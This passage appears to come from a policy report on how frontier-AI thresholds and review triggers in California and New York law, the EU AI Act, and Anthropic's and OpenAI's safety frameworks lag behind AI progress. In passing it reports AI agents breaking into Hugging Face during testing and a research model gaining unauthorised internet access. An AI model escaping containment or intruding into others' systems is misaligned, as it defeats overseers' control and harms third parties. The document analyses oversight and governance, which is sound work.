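There is much less evidence that anyone has blocked an update. California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, while Hacker's cases developed over decades. The closest parallel occurred before the act passed, when legislators trying to satisfy its opponents removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions. That made drift more likely, whether or not the opponents intended it.

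The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, could repeat ERISA's problem on a smaller scale. It would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If Congress then neglected its own rules, states couldn't fill the gap. The ban would expire after three years, though, so opponents of an update couldn't rely on it indefinitely.

### How 10^26 spread

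The 2023 executive order (Federal Register, 2023) set a threshold of 10^26 operations for models as a stopgap until the Secretary of Commerce defined something better. It also set a threshold of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. State legislators adopted the 10^26 figure for models but left out the cluster threshold, the lower threshold for biological models, and the Secretary's power to replace the figure.

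| Text | Models covered | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | The Secretary of Commerce |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus distilled versions costing over $5 million | The legislature |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Above 10^26 operations, including later training | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
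| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same as California | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state office from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Above 10^26 operations, if the developer's revenue exceeds $50 million | Congress, with yearly advice from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation from 2028 |

Illinois also uses California's definition, as Maldonado notes. New York is the most informative case because its legislators began with a different one. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model, but only if the developer had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. A small company that distilled somebody else's model would therefore have been exempt, but the act would have covered large laboratories' own smaller models, some of which may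 be very capable.

The original act also covered abilities that a model gains after training. Developers had to describe how they tested whether a model could become more dangerous when someone modified it, ran it with more computing power or combined it with other software. This requirement addressed several of the ways training compute stops being a reliable measure of capability.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They removed the provision on distilled models and replaced the testing language with California's. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definition of a frontier model as "lifted nearly verbatim" from SB 53.

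New York also replaced its original definition of a reportable incident with California's. The original had covered failures of a developer's technical controls and models acting on their own in ways no user had requested, if the event clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. Less than four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and California officials decided that the breach didn't meet the definition the two states now shared. Under New York's original wording, OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk, but nobody would have had to prove deception or an injury.

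The reasons for these changes had little to do with AI capabilities. Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* mentions concern that companies operating nationally would face a patchwork of rules. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports pressure from the technology industry. These are all arguments for matching California, but none shows that distilled models are safe.

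IAPP's *The new frontier* calls the result a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California's rules. But drafters don't always copy. According to the Congressional Research Service, Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, calls for classified tests of cyber abilities to decide which models its voluntary framework covers. The drafters of the Great American AI Act rewrote the states' definition of a safety incident so that it no longer required actual harm. They kept the 10^26 figure, which is striking because they were evidently willing to reconsider borrowed language.

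### What outsiders can't see

To show that a threshold misses capable models, someone has to know how much compute those models took to train. Developers rarely publish this, and the laws don't require them to. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act requires the public report on a new frontier model to give its release date, languages and intended uses, among other details, but not its training compute. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, though they can redact trade secrets. Incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from the state's public records law.

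Even full disclosure by covered developers would leave out the models below the reporting threshold, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to know about when training becomes more efficient. A company that concludes its model is below 10^26 operations has no duty to publish a report on it, and outsiders can't easily check that conclusion. The 2023 order had the same weakness, because it required companies to tell the government about their training plans, protection of model weights and red-team results only for models above the threshold.

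An earlier New York City law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools shows what can happen when companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies. Wright and colleagues (2024), cited by Bommasani and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. The researchers called this "null compliance" because they couldn't tell whether the other employers were breaking the law or had decided that it didn't cover them.

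For frontier AI, the best evidence of this problem is Anthropic's voluntary compute disclosure in December 2026. By then, three states had adopted the 10^26 definition without knowing that most of that year's Claude models were below it. Other developers have published no comparable figures, so outsiders don't know whether Anthropic is unusual.

Developers have reasons to keep some of this private, since details of a training run may help competitors. Bommasani and colleagues reply that companies can publish what their competitors already know with little harm to themselves, and can give more sensitive information to the government in confidence. A regulator could therefore learn enough to judge a threshold without developers having to publish every model's total training compute.

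Secrecy also makes drift harder to fight. As Galvin and Hacker explain, campaigners who want a rule updated usually have to show what would have happened if legislators had updated it earlier. That argument is complicated in any field, and in AI much of the evidence belongs to the companies the updated rule would regulate.

### Missing responsibility and false comfort

Safeguards may also go unexamined because nobody is assigned to review them. SB 53's findings, as reproduced by AGORA, describe a future need for more legislation but don't name anyone to decide when it has arisen. Research claims usually have no assigned reviewer either. A team that publishes a good result for a monitoring method has no duty to test the method on the next model or withdraw the claim.

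California did, however, assign its Department of Technology to review the definitions in SB 53. After each yearly review, the department "may" recommend changes, according to the National Law Review, but Reason Foundation doubts that it can persuade the legislature to adopt them. Nobody is responsible for acting on the review, since legislators can ignore a recommendation without explaining why.

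People may also see no need for a review because nothing has gone wrong. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and the design didn't allow for such damage. Each time, engineers examined the seals and decided that the remaining safety margin was enough, and they gradually came to treat the damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures, so following them more strictly would not have saved the crew.

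The space shuttle had completed 24 missions before the Challenger disaster. If each flight carried the same independent risk, 24 successes would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 12%. A short period without accidents is weak evidence of safety, and in AI the models change from one period to the next.

One possible parallel in AI is the irregular activity that OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026. If they came to regard it as routine, that would be a clear case of normalization. But the outside investigation didn't cover the company's response, so the public evidence doesn't show whether they did.

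The reporting rules could also create false comfort. From 2027, California's emergency office will publish anonymized summaries of the incident reports it receives, according to Reason Foundation. Since the office decided that the Hugging Face breach didn't have to be reported, a summary based on mandatory reports could leave it out. A legislator who read only the summary might conclude that there had been few incidents that year.

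### When review means loosening

Competition gives developers a reason to avoid reviews that might slow them down. Reviews also take staff and time, and AISI ran out of time with GPT-6 Astra.

The clearest evidence about competition comes from safeguards that developers did re-examine. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, and in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause unilaterally. Competition is therefore a better explanation for why a review may loosen a safeguard than for why no review happens.

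New York's amendments to its AI safety law show similar pressure. They removed a ban on deploying models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Cooley also lists an audit requirement and whistleblower protections among the provisions removed, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that legislators had removed both before the bill passed.

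The amendments also strengthened some duties. Large developers must now send the state regular summaries of risk from internal use, and any frontier developer must report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. New York gained more information but gave up its power to stop a dangerous release, so whether the law became weaker depends partly on how much the state does with that information.

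### The case for leaving rules alone

Developers plan large training runs in advance and need to know which rules will apply. Suppose a company budgets 8 × 10^25 operations for a model, and legislators lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 halfway through training. The company would have new duties for a model it had designed to stay below the old threshold. A shared definition also saves work. Reason Foundation warns that if five or ten more states wrote their own definitions, developers would have to follow a dozen different sets of rules.

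Constant revision burdens governments too. Officials who rewrite a definition every few months have less time to read the resulting reports, and companies may spend more effort on the new wording than on the risk. Writing rules that need fewer updates can reduce this burden. AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A duty to publish a safety framework can stay the same while the frameworks improve. But legislators still have to define which developers have that duty, and those definitions have become outdated faster than any other part of the state laws.

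The most serious argument for leaving a law alone is that reopening it gives its opponents another chance to weaken it. New York's experience supports this, and someone who values an imperfect safeguard may reasonably not want to risk it. But reopening a law can also strengthen it. Bommasani and colleagues note that California has amended its data breach notification law several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared. That law may be easier to strengthen because it makes companies disclose breaches, which gives legislators evidence that the old wording is too narrow.

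These arguments are good reasons to limit how often a rule changes, but much weaker reasons not to review it, since a review can end with a decision to keep the rule and a record of why.

### Which causes the AI record supports best

Copying and secrecy are the best-supported explanations, and each makes the other worse. A state that departs from the common definition has to justify the extra cost it imposes on developers, who hold most of the evidence that could justify it. New York gave up its broader definition in March 2026, nine months before Anthropic disclosed how little compute many of its models had needed.

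Hacker's theory fits what has happened to the 10^26 threshold well, but his account of deliberate blocking is largely untested in AI. The first real test will come when a state agency recommends a new definition and the legislature must decide whether to adopt it. Normalization of deviance is still mostly an analogy. OpenAI and California both began reviewing their rules within months of the Hugging Face breach, so any comfort they had taken from the absence of accidents disappeared once a serious incident became public.

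## Reassessment triggers in developers' safety frameworks

Most large AI developers have promised to review their rules without waiting for a public embarrassment, which is what prompted OpenAI and California to review theirs. METR compared twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe how the company will update its policy, and nine specify when it will test its models. The value of such a promise depends on who decides that the triggering event has happened, and on whether anyone else can tell that it has.

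### What sets off a review

| Trigger | Example | Who decides that it has fired | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Anthropic's risk reports, every three to six months | Anthropic, within limits set by the calendar | Anyone, for the date; outside reviewers, for the content |
| Growth in effective compute | Anthropic's fourfold rule, before its February 2026 rewrite | Anthropic's staff | Almost nobody outside, because training compute is usually secret |
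| Capability measurement | OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels, Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels", Microsoft's scale from low to critical | The company's own staff | Evaluators whom the company lets in |
| Incident | OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 | OpenAI's management | Victims and reporters, if the effects reach outsiders |
| New release | OpenAI's duty to protect a "High" model before deploying it | The company | Anyone, for a public release; few people, for internal use |

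Dates are the easiest trigger to check. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), so a late one would be obvious. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. This is a real check, though the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance.

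Capability measurements are much harder for outsiders to verify. Google DeepMind's capability levels are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. Microsoft describes its levels in words because it thinks the science of measuring these risks is still too young for rigid definitions, so someone at the company has to judge whether a model fits the description. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the accounts of possible harm that the levels depend on.

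Upgrading a model's safeguards can trigger a review. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* required staff who upgraded a model's protections to test the model again to confirm that it didn't need the next level of protection.

### How far a model can move between reviews

Until February 2026, Anthropic required staff to reassess a model once its effective compute had grown fourfold, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

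Suppose that training compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 6-fold. These rates are illustrative. Effective compute then grows 5 × 6 = 30-fold a year, and the time t, in years, until it has grown fourfold is:

t = ln 4 / ln 30 ≈ 0.41

That is about five months. If a company reviewed only every six months, effective compute would grow about 5.5-fold (the square root of 30) between reviews.

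Which trigger is met first depends on the growth rate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example of normal progress in which compute and efficiency each triple in a year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow fourfold | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
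| 9-fold (Anthropic's example of normal progress) | 7.6 months | 3-fold |
| 30-fold (illustrative) | 4.9 months | 5.5-fold |
| 81-fold (double the normal rate) | 3.8 months | 9-fold |

A six-month schedule triggers reassessment before the fourfold rule does if effective compute grows less than 16-fold a year. A schedule that is stricter than the fourfold rule at the normal growth rate therefore becomes looser if progress speeds up past that point. If a developer kept its training compute constant while efficiency still grew 6-fold a year, its effective compute would take about nine months to grow fourfold. Since Anthropic has trained leading models with less compute than outsiders expected, a company probably shouldn't drop the schedule and rely on compute growth alone.

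Shorter intervals can also lead to rushed tests, which can easily miss an ability. Anthropic's original policy required tests every three months, and in October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one round three days late. It said the delay had let its staff get better performance out of the models, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The delay was minor, but the extension doubled the time in which a model could improve without a new review.

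### Anthropic's AI-research threshold

Anthropic has long treated AI that speeds up AI research as a danger in its own right, because every other dangerous ability might then arrive sooner. In March 2025 it set one threshold for such AI at the ability to fully automate entry-level research work and another at a dramatic acceleration of progress.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming hard to rule out that models like Opus 4.6 had reached the entry-level threshold. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. The new threshold covered systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers, which is much more than a junior employee can do. A separate category for AI systems in a position to sabotage important work served part of the old threshold's purpose.

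The rewrite also changed what happens after a threshold is crossed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The 2026 policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

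By July, a model would meet the AI-research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It would also meet the threshold if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" progress in overall capabilities at double the earlier rate, provided that automation was plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seemed likely to bring further acceleration. The earlier rate is the fastest progress sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

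Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test. In Anthropic's example, if compute still tripled each year, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold instead of 3-fold to reach the 81-fold total. That is three years of efficiency gains in one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much research labor would have to speed up to achieve this. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so in a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labor has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in efficiency gains. That comes to between 4- and 9-fold, and perhaps 10-fold once the easy ideas are gone.

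In April, Anthropic clarified that its threshold meant doubled progress, not doubled productivity for each researcher. The distinction is sound, because researchers who work twice as fast don't necessarily produce better models twice as fast. But Anthropic chose the reading under which the threshold would be met later, probably much later if Cotra's arithmetic is roughly right.

### From the August report to the November filing

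In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). It still rated the risk from automated research as "low", though with less conviction than before, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document. The company's best tests of the relevant skills had saturated.

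METR had already criticised the previous report, from February. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the case relied heavily on evidence Anthropic hadn't published. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. A staff survey central to the argument was small and coarse, and Anthropic hadn't addressed the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

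Anthropic gave METR both the public and private versions of its August report, which differed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private estimate of the acceleration as just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR also said the public report understated the acceleration.

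"Less than two" was a defensible summary of Anthropic's central estimate, but it was misleading because a reader would think the threshold was some way off.

METR's main assessment came out the same day. Between August 12 and October 29, its staff examined benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times. Other reasonable assumptions about the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

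METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted the report extensively. The company said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, notes that the missing material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

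Anthropic's concern has some merit, since a method for speeding up AI research would be dangerous if a careless competitor had it. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. Mowshowitz endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let legislators see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

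Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. In early November it told investors in its registration filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued on November 6 that it already had. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

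Under the policy, an expectation is enough, so this was a proper way to meet the threshold, but it is then unclear why the threshold hadn't been met in August. A company whose private estimate is just under two, and whose models keep getting better at research, has good reason to expect two soon. Anthropic could reply that its estimate was uncertain and that "expect" has no time limit, but the wording is flawed because it allows that reply. A definition such as "expect within six months" would be much harder to interpret too broadly or too narrowly.

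An earlier announcement might not have changed much inside Anthropic. The company's plans for this threshold include research into stronger security, logs of all critical development work, systematic alignment tests and outside review of its risk reports. Several of these were already under way, and none is a pause. Mild consequences make it easier for a developer to admit that it has met a trigger, which helps inform the public, but they also make the trigger a weaker safeguard.

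### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over one of OpenAI's triggers began in February 2026, when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was OpenAI's first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its framework required. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do.

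OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in tests or in the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. It was confident that it had complied with California's law, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

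Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

OpenAI may have been right about what its drafters intended. But it settled the question in the same document in which it cleared the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it used substitute tests. Whether a safeguard applies shouldn't depend on a condition that nobody can measure properly. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by publishing the clarification before it knew how the model would score.

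### Two pauses and a rewrite

OpenAI's framework had a wider gap, which became obvious that summer. Under the 2025 version, a "High" model needed security controls during development but didn't need the full safeguards until deployment. Only a "Critical" model needed safeguards against severe harm during development. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, the stage that the framework covered least.

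On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning and said it would rewrite its safety rules, Axios reported. From September 20 to October 1, it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. In both cases an incident prompted the review, and OpenAI decided how much to stop and for how long.

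The training pauses were real concessions in a competitive industry, but neither was long enough for an outside study like METR's at Anthropic, which took 11 weeks to assess one question. The second escape came about a month after the first pause began, which suggests that the early fixes were incomplete.

In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's new system, in which a model has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. The first review addresses the gap in the 2025 framework, under which a model could go from an experiment to daily use inside the company without anyone having to approve it. OpenAI also uses safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe.

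Staff can also use a good safety case to decide when to reassess safeguards. Suppose OpenAI argues that a model is safe to train because it can't reach the internet, and that if it did, monitors would detect it and staff could stop it. The September escape would have disproved the first claim, and the whole argument would have needed a review even if no one was hurt. A capability threshold can't trigger that review, since the model may be no more capable than it was the day before.

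The weakness is that someone has to judge the argument. Anthropic's policy likewise relies on strong arguments instead of fixed tests, and Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. When METR reviewed the February risk report, it accepted the conclusion but found the argument for it inadequate. A reviewer who worked for the developer, with a release date approaching, might have accepted that argument.

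### How well developers' own triggers have worked

Scheduled reviews have been the most effective trigger so far. Anthropic published its August risk report on schedule and used it to raise its risk ratings for two of four categories, though neither went above "low". One of the increases followed the discovery of a gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. No capability threshold would have caught the gap, because those thresholds test the model and the fault was in the safeguard.

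But METR's review of the report came out twelve weeks later. At the illustrative 30-fold rate, effective compute would have more than doubled in the meantime.

Capability triggers have been met less often and disputed more. The two clearest cases of 2026 are OpenAI's "High" rating in February and Anthropic's AI-research threshold in November. In both, the company and its critics disagreed about what the wording required. Developers acted fastest after incidents, which prompted both of OpenAI's pauses, but by then a model had already got out.

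Anthropic's thresholds also tended to change as its models approached them. The company replaced the entry-level research threshold two weeks after admitting that it was hard to rule out that a model had reached it. In May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, shortly before its unclear judgment about Mythos 5. In 2025, that threshold covered substantial help to the weapons program of a moderately resourced state, for instance by speeding up existing processes. By July 2026, a model had to substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The newer threshold is harder to meet because speeding up the work no longer counts, but easier because the team being helped can be much smaller than a state program.

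None of this proves that Anthropic moved its thresholds to avoid crossing them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the newer definitions as more detailed, and vague wording causes trouble only when a model gets close to a threshold. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of its changes, which is how outsiders know about them. As a simple precaution, Anthropic could judge the next model under both the old and new wording and publish both results. If they agreed, nobody would have reason to suspect the change.

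### What embedded evaluators add

Without METR's access, nobody outside Anthropic would have known that the public and private versions of the August report differed. Access to unreleased models also mattered because, as Mowshowitz notes, someone with data only on public models could reasonably have seen a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Adding the unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in a recent Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

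Anthropic went further in October and gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with its four assessors, and can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. This access is much better than testing a finished model for a few days, because the evaluators can see how a company reaches its decisions.

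Outside reviewers still can't decide whether a threshold has been met. METR could say that one had plausibly been crossed, but only Anthropic could declare it met. METR didn't try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information. METR had the right to disclose where redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even so, it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

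A company could give evaluators more influence without giving up control by promising to respond publicly, within a fixed time, whenever they find it plausible that a threshold has been crossed. Under such a promise, Anthropic would have had to explain its August wording in August or September, if METR had been able to report that early.

### Common thresholds

Because each company writes its own thresholds, outsiders can't easily compare them. OpenAI's "High" level for biology concerns a novice making a known weapon, and OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world that has no generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares its models with the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline is sensible, since a company that compared each model only with the previous one could keep finding small increases even as the total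 grew large. But with different baselines, two companies could test the same model and reach different answers.

For weapons and hacking, regulators or an industry body could start from the harm they want to prevent, estimate how much a given ability would add to it, and set the same threshold for everyone. The estimate should allow for whether the developer releases the model's weights. For automated research, expected harm is very hard to estimate, so the observed rate of AI progress is a more practical measure. The EU's code of practice also requires developers to define measurable levels of risk and always include at least one that the model hasn't yet reached, which is useful because it prevents a company from running out of thresholds.

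Common thresholds would also give competitors less reason to weaken their own. Anthropic has promised to follow its industry-wide recommendations in some situations where it can be confident that other developers do too, and it would prefer third parties to judge whether each company's safety arguments are good enough. Both require companies to agree first on what they are measuring. But a mistake in a common threshold would affect every developer at once.

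The hardest choice in setting a trigger for automated research is whose past progress to use as the baseline. Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which may make its later acceleration look larger than it was. The company was improving 1.9 times as fast as its own earlier rate, close to the threshold of two, but the figure was 1.4 when other developers' models were included. A company-specific baseline would therefore flag a developer that was only catching up, while an industry-wide baseline might miss a company that was pulling ahead. Regulators could calculate both figures and review a company when either reached two, but they would need data on unreleased models from every major developer.

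## Reassessment triggers in law

Anthropic replaced its entry-level research threshold two weeks after admitting that a model might have reached it. Nobody can change a threshold in law that quickly, so a legislature that wants its definitions to keep up with AI has to decide in advance who will review them, how often, and whether the reviewer can change them.

### California's yearly recommendation

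SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to assess recent evidence and recommend to the legislature whether and how to update three definitions, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Under Business and Professions Code section 22757.14, "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to companies at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced frontier developers. The department must make a recommendation even if it is to change nothing, but only the legislature can change a definition.

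The current definition of a frontier model already falls short of that standard. Anthropic's December disclosure showed that some record-setting models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the definition excludes them even though they are at the frontier. The department therefore has good reason to recommend a change to the definition in its first report.

It must also weigh five criteria, which the California Department of Technology set out when it asked for public comments:

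- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards
- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and governments
- whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it
- how simple that is to work out
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

The third and fourth criteria favor compute, which a developer can estimate before training. The fifth counts against it as long as developers keep their compute totals secret. On balance, the criteria make a lower compute threshold, or one combined with another test, more likely than a completely new measure.

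The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress passed the Great American AI Act with a 10^26 threshold, California would be under pressure to keep that figure. The department could still refuse to follow the federal definition, on the ground that a definition that misses frontier models defeats the purpose of SB 53.

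The schedule is slow for such a fast-moving field. The department accepted only comments that arrived before June 1, 2026, which was about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach became public and six months before Anthropic's disclosure. It can still consider later evidence on its own initiative. A new definition passed by the legislature in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, 19 months after comments closed. At efficiency gains of 2.5- to 6-fold a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 4 to 17 in that time. The state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists yearly due dates up to 2039 and gives no end date for the reports.

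SB 53 also requires each large frontier developer to review its own safety framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The framework must describe how the developer will update it, including any criteria that trigger an update. This gives those triggers some legal force, though the developer still chooses them.

### What the earlier drafts would have allowed

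The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which was vetoed, would have let the state's Government Operations Agency change the compute thresholds by regulation, without a new law. If the agency hadn't acted by January 1, 2027, the original definition would have stayed in force. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations before they took effect, according to the California Legislature's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. The bill adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year but had no similar formula for compute, even though the amount of compute needed for a given ability changes much faster than prices do.

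In his veto message, Newsom wrote that regulation has to "keep pace with the technology itself". The July 2025 version of SB 53 tried to do this through the attorney general, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Until 2027, the bill would have covered any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. After that, the attorney general could have redefined "large developer" by regulation and updated the definition every year.

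The attorney general couldn't use this power to extend the law to poorer developers, or to ones well behind the frontier, without new legislation. But if such developers might create a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general had to report this promptly and propose a way to manage it. The final act doesn't give any official this duty.

By September 2025, legislators had replaced the attorney general's power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology, to address opponents' concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified both versions by saying that the bill "remains responsive to technological advancements". That description fits the first version much better, because the attorney general could have responded to advances directly, whereas the department can only give advice.

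The table compares four stages of California's policy. The July 2025 column includes amendments that the committee proposed that month.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as passed | State recommendations, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing who is covered | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, after yearly advice | Baseline standards for all AI companies |
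| Outside audits | Required | Yearly, from 2030 | Not required | Independent testing at every stage |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut models down | Developers disclose whether they can | Not required | The state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Loss of control that developers must report | Any that demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Any that causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Any that causes death or injury | Wider incident reporting |

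The narrower incident definition mattered most in 2026. The July 2025 wording would have required developers to report deception by a model whether or not the deception was shown to materially increase catastrophic risk. The duty also applied to all of a covered developer's general-purpose models, regardless of training compute. With that wording, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that it didn't have to report the Hugging Face breach.

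The yearly review can't fix this gap because it covers the definitions that decide which companies and models the law applies to, but not the definition of an incident. Even if the department had finished its first report before July, the gap would probably have remained.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers the legislature has given it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. Under Article 51, the Commission must make such changes when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The article sets no deadline for considering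 whether a change is necessary.

The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, which subjects it to the full set of duties. The Commission has to consider criteria such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. This power lets it regulate a small distilled model with unusual abilities without lowering the threshold for everybody. The developer can ask for a reassessment, but no sooner than six months after the designation.

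To use this power, the Commission must know that the model exists and have some idea of what it can do. Developers of most general-purpose models must record how much compute they used in training and give the figure to the Commission's AI Office if it asks. A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model that meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel must give its reasons, but the Commission decides what to do.

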